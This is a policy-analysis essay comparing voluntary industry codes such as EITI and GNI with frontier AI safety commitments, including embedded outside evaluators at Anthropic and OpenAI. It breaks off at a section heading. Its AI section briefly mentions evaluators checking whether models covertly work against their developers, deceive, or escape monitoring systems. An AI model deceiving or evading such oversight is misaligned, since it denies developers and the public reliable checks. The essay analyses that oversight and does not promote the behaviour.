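EITI calls its assessment Validation. Under the procedure in EITI (2025), the national group first assembles its evidence, and the public can submit views on how well the three sides work together. A team at EITI's International Secretariat drafts an assessment, and the group has four weeks to respond. A Board committee considers the result, with input from an outside expert, and the full Board decides. All the documents are confidential until the Board's decision. EITI then publishes them, except for comments it agrees to keep confidential.

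Each requirement gets 0 points if the country has done nothing about it, 25 for a poor performance, 50 for a limited one, 70 for a good one, 90 if the country has done everything required and 100 if it has done the expected and encouraged things too. A country that repeats a poor, limited or good result but has made progress since the previous assessment gets 10 points more. EITI averages these points within three components and combines them as follows:

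Overall score = (E + T + O) / 3 + b

E, T and O are the average scores for stakeholder engagement, transparency, and outcomes and impact, respectively, and b is a bonus of up to three points for using EITI effectively, for instance against corruption. A country with component scores of 70, 80 and 90 and a bonus of 2 would get 82, which counts as "very good".

The formula can give a single transparency requirement very little weight. Each of the four engagement requirements counts for one twelfth of the overall score, but there are up to 27 transparency requirements, so each may count for as little as one eighty-first. A country with 90 on everything else could score zero for comprehensive disclosure of taxes and revenues, the original purpose of EITI, and lose only about 1.1 points, which would still leave it rated "very good". Such a country would probably fail related requirements too,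 and the Board can suspend any country that plainly ignores a significant part of the standard. Still, the score for the disclosure requirement is a better guide than the total to whether a government publishes its oil income.

EITI protects engagement more directly. It suspends any country with a poor score for the participation of government, companies or civil society, regardless of the overall result. If the score is limited, EITI sets corrective actions with a deadline and suspends the country if it makes no progress. This is a sensible priority, because local critics can point out false or missing figures between assessments only if they are free to speak.

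EITI revised the model in 2025 and scheduled the first assessments under it, of Albania, Argentina, Senegal and the UK, for that July. Countries that score 80 or more now wait four to five years for their next assessment, partly because countries had asked for a lighter burden. A mid-term review follows up on requirements where a country did badly. The longer interval saves work, but a high score may reflect a previous government's performance.

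#### Suspension, delisting and the Board's votes

A country with an overall score below 50 is suspended until the score improves. A country is also suspended for late data, and the Board delists it if that suspension lasts more than a year. The Board can also delist a country that repeatedly fails to make progress. The Board considers circumstances such as political upheaval, the size of the country's extractive sector and the good faith of its national group, so the outcome does not depend on the scores alone. A delisted country can reapply at any time.

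Validation deadlines are firm unless a country can show continuous progress and exceptional circumstances. Addeh (2026), in *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request*, reports that Nigeria asked for an extra year because it lacked the money to prepare. The Board did not consider this exceptional and told Nigeria that validation had to start on 1 July 2026. The refusal shows that the Board will enforce a timetable against a large oil producer, although doing so is easier than delisting one.

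The Secretariat's assessors are outsiders to the country they assess, so their check is more independent than peer review under the Voluntary Principles. It is not fully independent of the members, because another team in the same Secretariat helps the country prepare and the members' representatives on the Board make the final decision. The articles in EITI (2023) provide for a Board of 21: a chair, nine country representatives, six from companies and five from civil society. At most three of the nine may come from supporting countries, which back EITI without being subject to Validation, so at least six come from countries that EITI assesses.

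The EITI Board tries to reach consensus. If it votes, a decision needs 13 votes in favour, including at least one third of each constituency and one third of the representatives of implementing countries. With six such representatives, two votes meet that last condition, so a delisting could pass over the objections of the other four if enough other members supported it. Under the Voluntary Principles' 2024 rules, just over a quarter of the voting companies could block an expulsion. EITI's rule gives governments less power to protect each other than those rules give companies, although any nine members can defeat a proposal by withholding their votes.

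#### What supporting companies promise

Any oil, gas or mining company that makes material payments in an EITI implementing country has to report them, whether or not it supports EITI. A company can also become a "supporting company", which means paying an annual contribution and accepting nine expectations.

Several of these repeat what such a company would have to disclose in an EITI country anyway, but others go further. A supporting company should publish its payments in countries outside EITI, project by project, or explain why it cannot. It should also publish an anti-corruption policy, check its business partners and publicly support the disclosure of contracts. The duty to publish payments outside EITI countries is the most informative, because no national group or Validation covers those payments.

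The Secretariat assesses these companies about every three years and publishes the results. A company that falls short is encouraged to close the gaps and is reassessed once it says it has. The main consequence of falling short is lower priority when the company constituency nominates people for EITI's Board, since companies that meet every expectation come first. The Board can end a company's membership for a serious breach of the articles or conduct seriously contrary to EITI's principles, but a company does not automatically lose membership for missing an expectation. EITI is thus considerably stricter with governments than with its supporting companies.

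### GNI and the test of good faith

GNI's member companies commit to principles on freedom of expression and privacy. Their conduct is hard to grade by results, because counting how often a company refuses government orders would partly measure which governments it deals with. A telecoms company ordered to cut off a region's internet may have no lawful way to refuse, and one that operates only in liberal democracies may never get such an order.

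GNI instead judges companies on their effort. According to GNI's *Assessment Toolkit*, each company undergoes an independent assessment every two to three years, and GNI's Board then decides whether the company has made a "good faith effort" to put the principles into practice and is improving. GNI's *Foster Accountability* explains that the assessors examine internal documents and interview employees. They review the company's processes and a set of case studies.

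The case studies help to detect decoupling. Suppose a company's rules say that a lawyer must examine every government demand for a user's data and challenge any that is too broad. The process review can confirm that the rule exists and that the lawyers know about it. A case study can follow one demand from arrival to response, and may reveal that an engineer in a local office handed over the data without consulting a lawyer. It will reveal this only if someone picks that demand, so the choice of cases matters as much as the assessor's skill.

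A GNI assessor has more access than a peer reviewer under the Voluntary Principles. But GNI's *Assessment FAQ* says that, before the Board reads the report, the company may correct factual errors and suggest some revisions and redactions under GNI's rules for privileged and confidential material. An Accountability Committee then makes an initial determination and the Board makes the final one. Redactions may be necessary to protect legal advice, but they can also leave the Board with less information than the assessor had.

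#### Choosing and paying the assessor

According to GNI's *Accredited Assessors*, only organisations that GNI has accredited under public criteria for independence and competence can carry out assessments. One is Anthesis, a consultancy with more than 1,000 staff. GNI also trains the assessors. These measures prevent a company from hiring a sympathetic consultant with no knowledge of human rights.

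Accreditation determines which assessors are eligible, but a company might still choose one from the list and pay for the work. An assessor who depends on member companies for repeat business would then have a reason to avoid a reputation for harshness, and GNI's control of the list would be the main check on this incentive. The incentive would be weaker if GNI assigned the assessor and paid from a common fund. The published criteria for independence cannot remove it altogether, because an assessor with no other tie to a company may still want the next contract.

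#### What outsiders learn

GNI publishes a summary for each assessment cycle. Its *Assessment Reports* explains that GNI aggregates the cases and leaves some anonymous so that companies can keep resisting excessive government demands. This is a stronger reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment, because a government that learned how a company had delayed or narrowed its orders could write the next order differently.

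Anonymous cases, however, are of little use to someone deciding whether to trust a particular company. The fourth cycle covered 11 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nokia and Vodafone, according to GNI's *2021/2022 Company Assessments*. If a summary doesn't name the company involved, a reader may not be able to tell which of the 11 resisted a surveillance order, for example, or which was responsible for a failure.

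The Board's verdict applies to each company by name. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Global Network Initiative Releases Public Report on the 2015/16 Independent Assessments* carries GNI's announcement that Facebook, Google, LinkedIn, Microsoft and Yahoo were all "compliant", which GNI defined as making good-faith efforts to implement the principles and to improve over time. A company with poor but improving safeguards could meet that definition, while one with excellent safeguards might raise questions if it had made no recent progress. Because all five received the same verdict, readers could not use it to rank them, but they could use it to distinguish the five from companies that had never allowed an assessment.

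A fifth assessment cycle began in July 2024, with changes that GNI's Board approved after an internal review. The standard is still good faith with improvement over time. This suits a code meant to get companies to admit problems and fix them, but the Board has to decide how slowly a company can improve before its progress no longer counts as evidence of good faith.

### The four codes side by side

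GNI's assessors have the best access to private information, since they can question employees and read internal files, but most of what they learn stays with the Board. EITI tells the public the most. It publishes its assessments and, in many cases, figures that readers can check for themselves. It can do so partly because it covers payments, which both payer and recipient record. No comparable pair of records exists for a beating at a factory gate or a quiet request for someone's emails.

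In the table, "public" refers to information about members' performance or the code's decisions, not the rulebooks. The row on money covers contributions to the codes as well as the cost of checks, because relying on members for money can affect a code's judgement even when they do not pay the checker directly.

| | Voluntary Principles | ICoCA | EITI | GNI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Companies that extract or develop natural resources, governments, NGOs | Private security companies, governments, civil society groups | Countries as implementers or supporters, companies, civil society groups | Internet and telecoms companies, alongside other stakeholders |
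| What members report | An annual report and a periodic presentation to other members | An annual self-assessment | Payments, revenues, production, contracts and more | Documents and staff interviews, given to an assessor |
| Who verifies | Other members, from the company's own account | An outside certification body for the management system, and ICoCA for monitoring | EITI's Secretariat, with the Board deciding | A GNI-accredited assessor, with the Board deciding |
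| Who pays | Companies pay annual fees and NGOs pay nothing | Companies pay application fees and dues, and donors contribute | Supporting companies contribute, and countries budget for their national process | Not clear for assessments |
| What is public | A summary without names, and whatever each member chooses to publish | Certified status and Board minutes | Country data, scores and assessment documents, and results for supporting companies | The Board's findings and a summary with aggregated cases |
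| Gravest sanction | Expulsion by the plenary | Not named in its guides for companies | Delisting for a country, loss of membership for a company | At the end of an assessment, a finding that the company has not met its obligations |

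## What frontier AI commitments ask of their signatories

Google, Meta and Microsoft, whose handling of government orders GNI assesses, have also signed commitments on how they build AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller developers have signed such commitments too. Most of these are promises by companies to governments. The commitments are multi-stakeholder only in a loose sense, because no NGO votes on who joins, what counts as a breach or what the consequences are. Nearly all the companies are signatories rather than members, because there is usually no organization to join.

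### Promises made at the White House and in Seoul

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced that seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had accepted eight voluntary commitments. Eight more, including IBM and Nvidia, signed that September, and Apple followed in 2024. The White House published no criteria for joining. It chose which companies to approach, so a signature showed that a company was important enough to invite and willing to accept.

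The companies promised to have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to guard their unreleased models against theft, and to publish reports on what their models can and cannot do. The reports were due "for all new significant model public releases within scope", but commitments about particular models covered only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", which at the time included GPT-4 and Claude 2. On a literal reading, a company could release a model slightly weaker than its rival's best without publishing a report on it.

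The 2023 text did not specify who the outside testers should be or how much time they should get. It assigned nobody to check whether a company had kept its word and set no penalty for failure. The US Federal Trade Commission may still accuse a company that breaks a public promise of deceiving the public, but it would do so under ordinary consumer protection law, and a vague promise is hard to prove false.

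Britain and South Korea brought in more companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen, including France's Mistral, Samsung, China's Zhipu and Elon Musk's xAI, accepted the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* there, and four more did so later. The governments again drew up the list without publishing entry criteria.

Each signatory promised to publish a frontier AI safety framework, a policy that states which AI capabilities the company treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. The frameworks were due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. Each company also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

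That goes much further than anything in the 2023 text. But the company chooses the threshold, measures the model against it and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Suppose a company sets its threshold at a model that can design a new pathogen. A model that can only help a biology graduate recreate a known pathogen would fall below that threshold, so the company could release it without breaking its promise, even if outsiders were worried.

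Outside checks are optional under the Seoul text. Companies agree to consider the results of external evaluations "as appropriate", and to explain "how, if at all" governments, civil society, academics and the public take part in assessing risks. A company could meet the second commitment by stating that no outsiders take part. It may also withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. The company presumably judges that proportion itself. There is no body that hears complaints or can remove a company from the list of signatories.

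### The OECD's questionnaire and the Frontier Model Forum

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Its eleven actions include testing models before and after release and reporting incidents. Any organisation could declare that it followed the code, which governments had written.

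In February 2025 the OECD added a reporting process in which organisations fill in a seven-part questionnaire and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round, including Google, OpenAI and much smaller firms. The OECD does not inspect models or interview engineers to check the answers. The answers are still more useful to outsiders than the confidential reports under the Voluntary Principles, because everyone answers the same questions in public and readers can compare companies. An organisation that stops answering faces no penalty other than being absent from the published reports.

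Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Under the founding conditions, a member had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a "strong commitment" to their safety and be willing to contribute to joint work. Existing members judge how strong an applicant's commitment is. The requirement to develop frontier models depends more on model size than on conduct, so a careful developer of mid-sized models cannot join.

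The companies fund and run the Forum, which makes it a trade association. Its members share research and exchange information about threats and weaknesses in their models, which may well reduce risk. But the founding conditions include no audit and no procedure for expulsion, so outsiders can infer little from a company's membership except that it builds powerful models.

### The EU Code and the law behind it

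The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in July 2025, is voluntary but is based on a binding law, the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 the Act has required companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to document them and adopt a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

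These duties apply whether or not a company signs the Code. The Code describes one way of meeting them, and a signatory can point to the Code's measures to demonstrate compliance. A company that doesn't sign has to use other adequate means. Following the Code does not conclusively prove that a company obeys the Act, and signing without following it is not evidence of compliance.

Any provider can sign without the approval of existing signatories. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from about a thousand participants, including model developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. The Commission and the member states then judged the text adequate. Civil society had a larger role in drafting this text than in drafting the other texts, but it has no vote on whether a signatory complies.

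The Code has three chapters: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last applies only to providers of the most powerful models and has the most demanding checks:

- The company writes a safety framework and gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on each model.
- It reports serious incidents by fixed deadlines, starting at two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.
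- It has qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched for evaluators and found none.

The exception for a failed search is reasonable while few evaluators exist, but it gives a company some reason not to search hard. The public learns much less than the AI Office does, because companies publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks.

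A company can sign some chapters of the Code and not others. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to meet the Act's transparency and copyright requirements in its own way. It criticised the rest of the Code, particularly the copyright provisions. Meta refused to sign any of it, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act still applies to both companies. The Commission has indicated that companies outside the Code may receive more requests for information, and that following the Code may count in a company's favour when the Commission sets a fine. Because a company can refuse on legal grounds and still comply with the Act, Meta's refusal is weak evidence about the safety of its models.

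The AI Office spent the first year mostly helping signatories adapt. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, test a model or appoint independent experts to do so, require safeguards, and order a company to restrict or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the other commitments carries a comparable penalty. Fines apply to breaches of the Act, not of the Code, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

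### The White House Accord of September 2026

The US federal government still relies on voluntary commitments. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme under which the government would examine frontier models before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that a framework came out of a White House meeting with the large AI companies that August, and that smaller developers are unhappy about its secrecy. Without access to the rules, a developer can hardly decide whether to join, and outsiders cannot tell what joining proves.

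The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, by contrast, is public and fits on one page. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both the 2023 and the Seoul commitments, are not among the six. Under the Accord, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should establish four layers of control:

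1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it does what its developers intend) during training and use;
2. an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that the company fixes problems;
3. an outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

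Only the third layer brings in an outsider. The text calls for "an independent external auditor or evaluator" without defining independence, and the two roles may involve quite different work. An auditor might check whether staff followed a procedure, while an evaluator might try to make a model misbehave. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common auditor and no single testing method. The company therefore chooses the checker and, in practice, much of what the checker looks for. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. This is a fair question, although she has a commercial interest in strict rules because her firm sells accredited AI assurance.

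Better rules on independence would not make the tests more reliable. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results are meaningful outside the test settings. An honest auditor could therefore confirm that a company's controls passed every test and still be wrong about how its models will behave later.

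None of the four layers includes a duty to publish. The auditor reports to a committee of the company's own directors, although the stated aim, as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, is to give "each company, its customers, and the public confidence" in the technology. The Accord also sets no consequence for a breach. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, however, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later.

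The next step came on 3 December, when members of the administration's AI task force met the six signatories. The White House then announced dates, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for internal controls |
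| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

The Accord's deadlines make it easier to check, since anyone can ask a company on 1 January who its auditor is. However, the order is odd because companies are due to have an auditor a month before the minimum standards, and a third-party check needs stated criteria. The auditor might usefully help write the criteria, but if each company sets its own minimum, an auditor can truthfully report that weak controls meet a weak standard. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to agree on common standards and best practices, which would reduce this problem if the results were demanding and public.

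### What Anthropic's evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised something more specific than the Accord. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies should slow the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, his first step was for each frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. The evaluators would verify that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this a great idea and promised that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

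Employee-like access matters because a visiting tester sees what the company has prepared, while an employee can read old message threads, hear a complaint over lunch and check it against the logs. An employee may therefore find problems that the company did not know about or did not intend to mention.

Anthropic announced its arrangements on 15 October. Six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, now have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of the models' architecture remain off limits. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

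- At the first level, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is at this level and is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a company risk report.
- Evaluators at the second level receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge publicly.
- The third level adds employee-like access. Only METR has it.

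Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted text. These publication rights are strong by the standard of the older codes, since GNI's assessors report to its Board and not to the public. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that, outside the excluded subjects, Anthropic's staff may talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

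METR's access still depends on the company it examines. Anthropic chose METR, wrote the levels and decides who moves up. Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets, and that Anthropic became more open as talks went on. No outside body could stop Anthropic from becoming less open again, although METR could presumably tell the public if that happened.

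Accenture, a large consultancy, is a harder case. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence among the things an evaluator needs, and this includes holding no equity in the company it evaluates. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is to test whether Anthropic's models behave as intended. But Anthropic pays for this work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since forming a partnership in December 2025, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture is too large to need Anthropic's fees to survive, so it may not count as financially dependent. But a harsh report could damage the partnership, which may be worth more to Accenture than the evaluation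 fees.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI took longer. In September it published principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A delay makes sense for a security hole that others could exploit, but less so for a finding that merely embarrasses the company. On 16 November OpenAI named four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table gives the known terms.

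| Assessor | What it examines | Time | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | A team of six for four months | Interviews mainly with staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |
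| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward), and the systems that monitor models | Not stated | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December | No publication of results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest account of the terms. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and lends equipment. OpenAI approves the staff who come in and decides on each request for more access. It may also ask Transluce to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information", a phrase that could cover nearly everything an embedded assessor sees. Transluce controls the rest of its report and will publish which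 requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full version and hears disputes.

The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most serious restriction. Companies keep their newest and most capable models internal for some time before release, and they never release some of them. Transluce will be able to examine at least one internal model, but the public will read only about models already released.

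Under an unusual rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for a week. Apollo can report this if the logs show the gap. If Apollo has no access to the logs and OpenAI declines to confirm the story, Apollo can report only that OpenAI declined to provide an attestation and how this limits Apollo's conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours, but it also gives the company some control over whether Apollo can publish evidence that insiders are best placed to supply.

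Employees may be reluctant to give assessors information. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for, in its words, violating its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports both his account and the company's reply. An outsider cannot tell who is right, but the dispute alone could discourage an engineer from talking to an assessor.

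Critics say the programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects to OpenAI's control over staff and interviews. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

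The critics are right that OpenAI has not given employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and it has no obvious reason to understate it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI publicly said the pilots support its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz finds this plausible. The Accord requires only some independent auditor or evaluator, so four short pilots could satisfy it while falling well short of what Altman had promised in September.

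The pilots also improve on earlier practice, when evaluators mostly worked from outside. In a review of OpenAI's methods for testing a model it was about to release openly, METR (2025) disclosed that it had removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, without changing its conclusions. The new agreements let assessors see far more, and some require or allow them to tell readers what is missing.

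### Where civil society sits

Non-profit groups now do more in these arrangements than the formal texts suggest. METR (at Anthropic, for example) and Transluce work inside companies, with access that an NGO in the Voluntary Principles has never had. But companies invite them in only as checkers. Unlike NGOs in the older codes, which have little access but can vote, they cannot vote on the company's standing, block a weak rule or admit another evaluator.

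Groups that speak for people whom AI might harm have a limited role. They could contribute to the EU Code while the experts were drafting it. Under the Seoul commitments, companies can choose whether to involve them in risk assessments. In October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it is to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, among others, and report within 120 days. That consultation concerns government policy and gives nobody a role in assessing the six signatories.

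### The AI commitments side by side

The table uses the same headings as the one for the older codes. "Not specified" means that the commitment itself leaves the matter open.

| | Who may join | What signatories report | Who verifies | Who pays | What is public | Gravest sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Companies that the White House invited | Capabilities, limits and test results of major new models | Nobody; outsiders take part in red-teaming | Not specified | The companies' model reports | None |
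| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies that the British and South Korean governments assembled | A safety framework and how the company applies it | The company, with outside evaluators "as appropriate" | Not specified | The frameworks, minus sensitive material | None |
| G7 code and OECD reporting | Any organisation that develops advanced AI | Answers to a common questionnaire | Nobody | Not specified | The answers | None |
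| Frontier Model Forum | Frontier developers that existing members accept | Information shared among members | Nobody | Member companies | Research and technical reports | None in the founding conditions |
| EU Code of Practice | Any provider of general-purpose models, for all or some chapters | Model documentation and, for the most powerful models, risk reports and incidents | The AI Office, and independent evaluators with exceptions | Companies bear their own costs | Summaries where necessary | Fines of up to 3% of turnover and recall of a model, both under the AI Act |
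| White House Accord, 2026 | Six companies so far, with no published entry test | Reports to a committee of the company's board | An auditor or evaluator that the company hires | The company | No duty to publish | None |
| Anthropic's evaluator pledge | Anthropic, which chooses its evaluators | Internal systems and staff knowledge, open to METR with exclusions | METR, with narrower roles for SecureBio and Accenture | Anthropic pays Accenture; some non-profits may use their own funds | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | None beyond a critical report |
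| OpenAI's evaluator pledge | OpenAI, which chooses its assessors | Selected models, records and staff | Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, each on one subject | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers its computing costs | Assessors' reports, with redactions and limits on internal models | None beyond a critical report |

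## Theory: when strict criteria make a code believable

The older codes and the AI commitments differ most in who checks a company and what happens when it breaches them. Economists and sociologists have several theories about how much such differences matter. They developed most of these theories by studying environmental programmes, which trade associations or governments often run without NGOs, but a company deciding whether to join, comply or pretend to comply faces similar incentives in a multi-stakeholder code.

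### A good name that members share

Economists call something a club good, such as a half-empty cinema, if its owner can keep people out and one person's use doesn't leave less for others. Potoski and Prakash (2013), in *Green Clubs*, apply this idea to voluntary environmental programmes, where the club good is the programme's reputation. Only members may use the name, and one member's use doesn't make it less valuable to the others. Members typically spend far more on complying with the rules than on dues.

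Outsiders have little reason to believe a company that simply announces it behaves well, because they can't see most of what it does and the company can drop its policy whenever it likes. A code's rules are harder for one company to change.

A club of this sort has two main problems. Too few companies join if compliance costs more than the reputation is worth. And if members can keep the name without doing the work, they shirk, and the name loses its value. Potoski and Prakash therefore separate a code's standards, which set how much a member has to do, from its "swords" (audits, disclosure and sanctions). Stricter standards make the name worth more but drive away companies for which compliance is expensive. Stronger swords reduce shirking but cost money.

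Outsiders can also weaken a code. Each buyer may hope that others will pay the higher price for responsibly mined copper. Or the public may punish companies for staying out but not reward them for joining, in which case a company's best choice is the cheapest membership that avoids criticism.

Members and outsiders also have to trust the people who run the code. Because reputations change slowly, a governing body could quietly relax the rules once the code has a good name. It could also tighten them after members have invested too much to leave. One remedy Potoski and Prakash discuss is to require a large majority for any change. This guards against both, but it also makes it harder to strengthen rules that were too weak from the start.

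Signalling theory adds a test of which criteria make the name informative. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* takes four conditions from the economist Michael Spence's work on signals. Membership must cost too much for companies that perform badly. Good performers must gain more from it than they pay. Someone credible, usually a third-party auditor, must check compliance. Outsiders must be able to reward or punish companies individually.

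Many criteria fail the first of these conditions. A flat annual fee fails it because careful and careless companies pay the same amount. An unannounced visit meets it, because a careful company loses only an afternoon while a careless one may lose its contracts. The last condition is a problem for codes that protect local people. Villagers can't switch to another mine the way a buyer can switch to another security firm, so a lender, customer or government has to act on the information membership provides.

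Certification should matter most as a signal when business partners don't know each other. In *The Strategic Use of Decentralized Institutions*, King, Lenox and Terlaak (2005) studied ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. They theorized that companies certify to reassure business partners who lack information or fear being cheated. If so, a supplier with buyers on another continent has more reason to certify than one whose customers regularly visit the plant.

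### When pretending pays

Suppose a code's label is worth 10 to a member when outsiders trust it. Complying costs a careful company 4. A careless company would have to spend more than 10 to comply, so it never does, but it can pretend for 1 by writing policies and sending someone to meetings. Exposure costs it 15 in all: the 10 that the label was worth, plus 5 in legal bills and other damage. If p is the chance of exposure, the company expects to gain

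10 − 1 − 15p

from pretending. Pretending pays unless 10 − 1 − 15p < 0, so p must exceed 0.6 to keep the careless company out.

This condition is hard to meet. Suppose again that a security company guards twelve factories and hides a beating at one of them. If an auditor picks two factories at random and never misses anything, p is only one in six. The auditor would have to visit eight factories to raise p above 0.6. With two visits, the loss from exposure would have to exceed 54 to deter the company.

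Careful companies are easier to keep honest. A careful company gains 6 by complying and an expected 9 − 15p by pretending to, so it does better by complying if p is above 0.2. When p is between 0.2 and 0.6, careful companies do what they promised, while careless ones join and pretend. Below 0.2, even careful companies slacken once they have the label, which economists call moral hazard. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox, 2003) argues that a programme without explicit penalties will probably suffer from both moral hazard and adverse selection.

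Making the label more valuable doesn't solve this. If a government gives contracts only to certified companies, the label might be worth 50, and a company would lose 55 if exposed. The careless company now pretends unless p exceeds 49/55, or about 0.89. Such a rule attracts more applicants, including more dishonest ones, so the code needs better checks.

Confidential reviews lower both p and the penalty for being caught. Suppose that with public reviews p is 0.7, so that pretending loses 1.5 on average. If the code makes the reviews confidential, villagers and journalists who could have contradicted the company never see what it claimed, and p might fall to 0.4. A company that fellow members catch keeps its label and gets a corrective plan, so it might lose 2. Pretending now gains 9 − 2 × 0.4 = 8.2 on average. Even if the reviewers caught every pretender, each would still gain 7, so no amount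 of checking can deter pretending while the penalty is smaller than the gain. A confidential code would need a heavier penalty, such as expulsion with a published reason.

If the code drops its checks, p is zero and a careless company gains 9 by joining. Suppose so many join that only 30% of members are careful. Once outsiders realise this, they value the label at 3, which is 30% of its former value. Complying still costs 4, so the careful companies leave. The label is then worth nothing, and the remaining members each lose the 1 they pay for it.

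Careful companies would have stayed if they had made up more than 40% of the members, because the label would then have been worth more than 4. A code can survive a fair number of pretenders. The collapse also depends on outsiders noticing who the members are. Until they do, the label keeps its value of 10, the careful companies stay, and the code remains merely reputational. The survival of a weakly checked code is therefore poor evidence that its members behave well.

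### Why rivals might police each other

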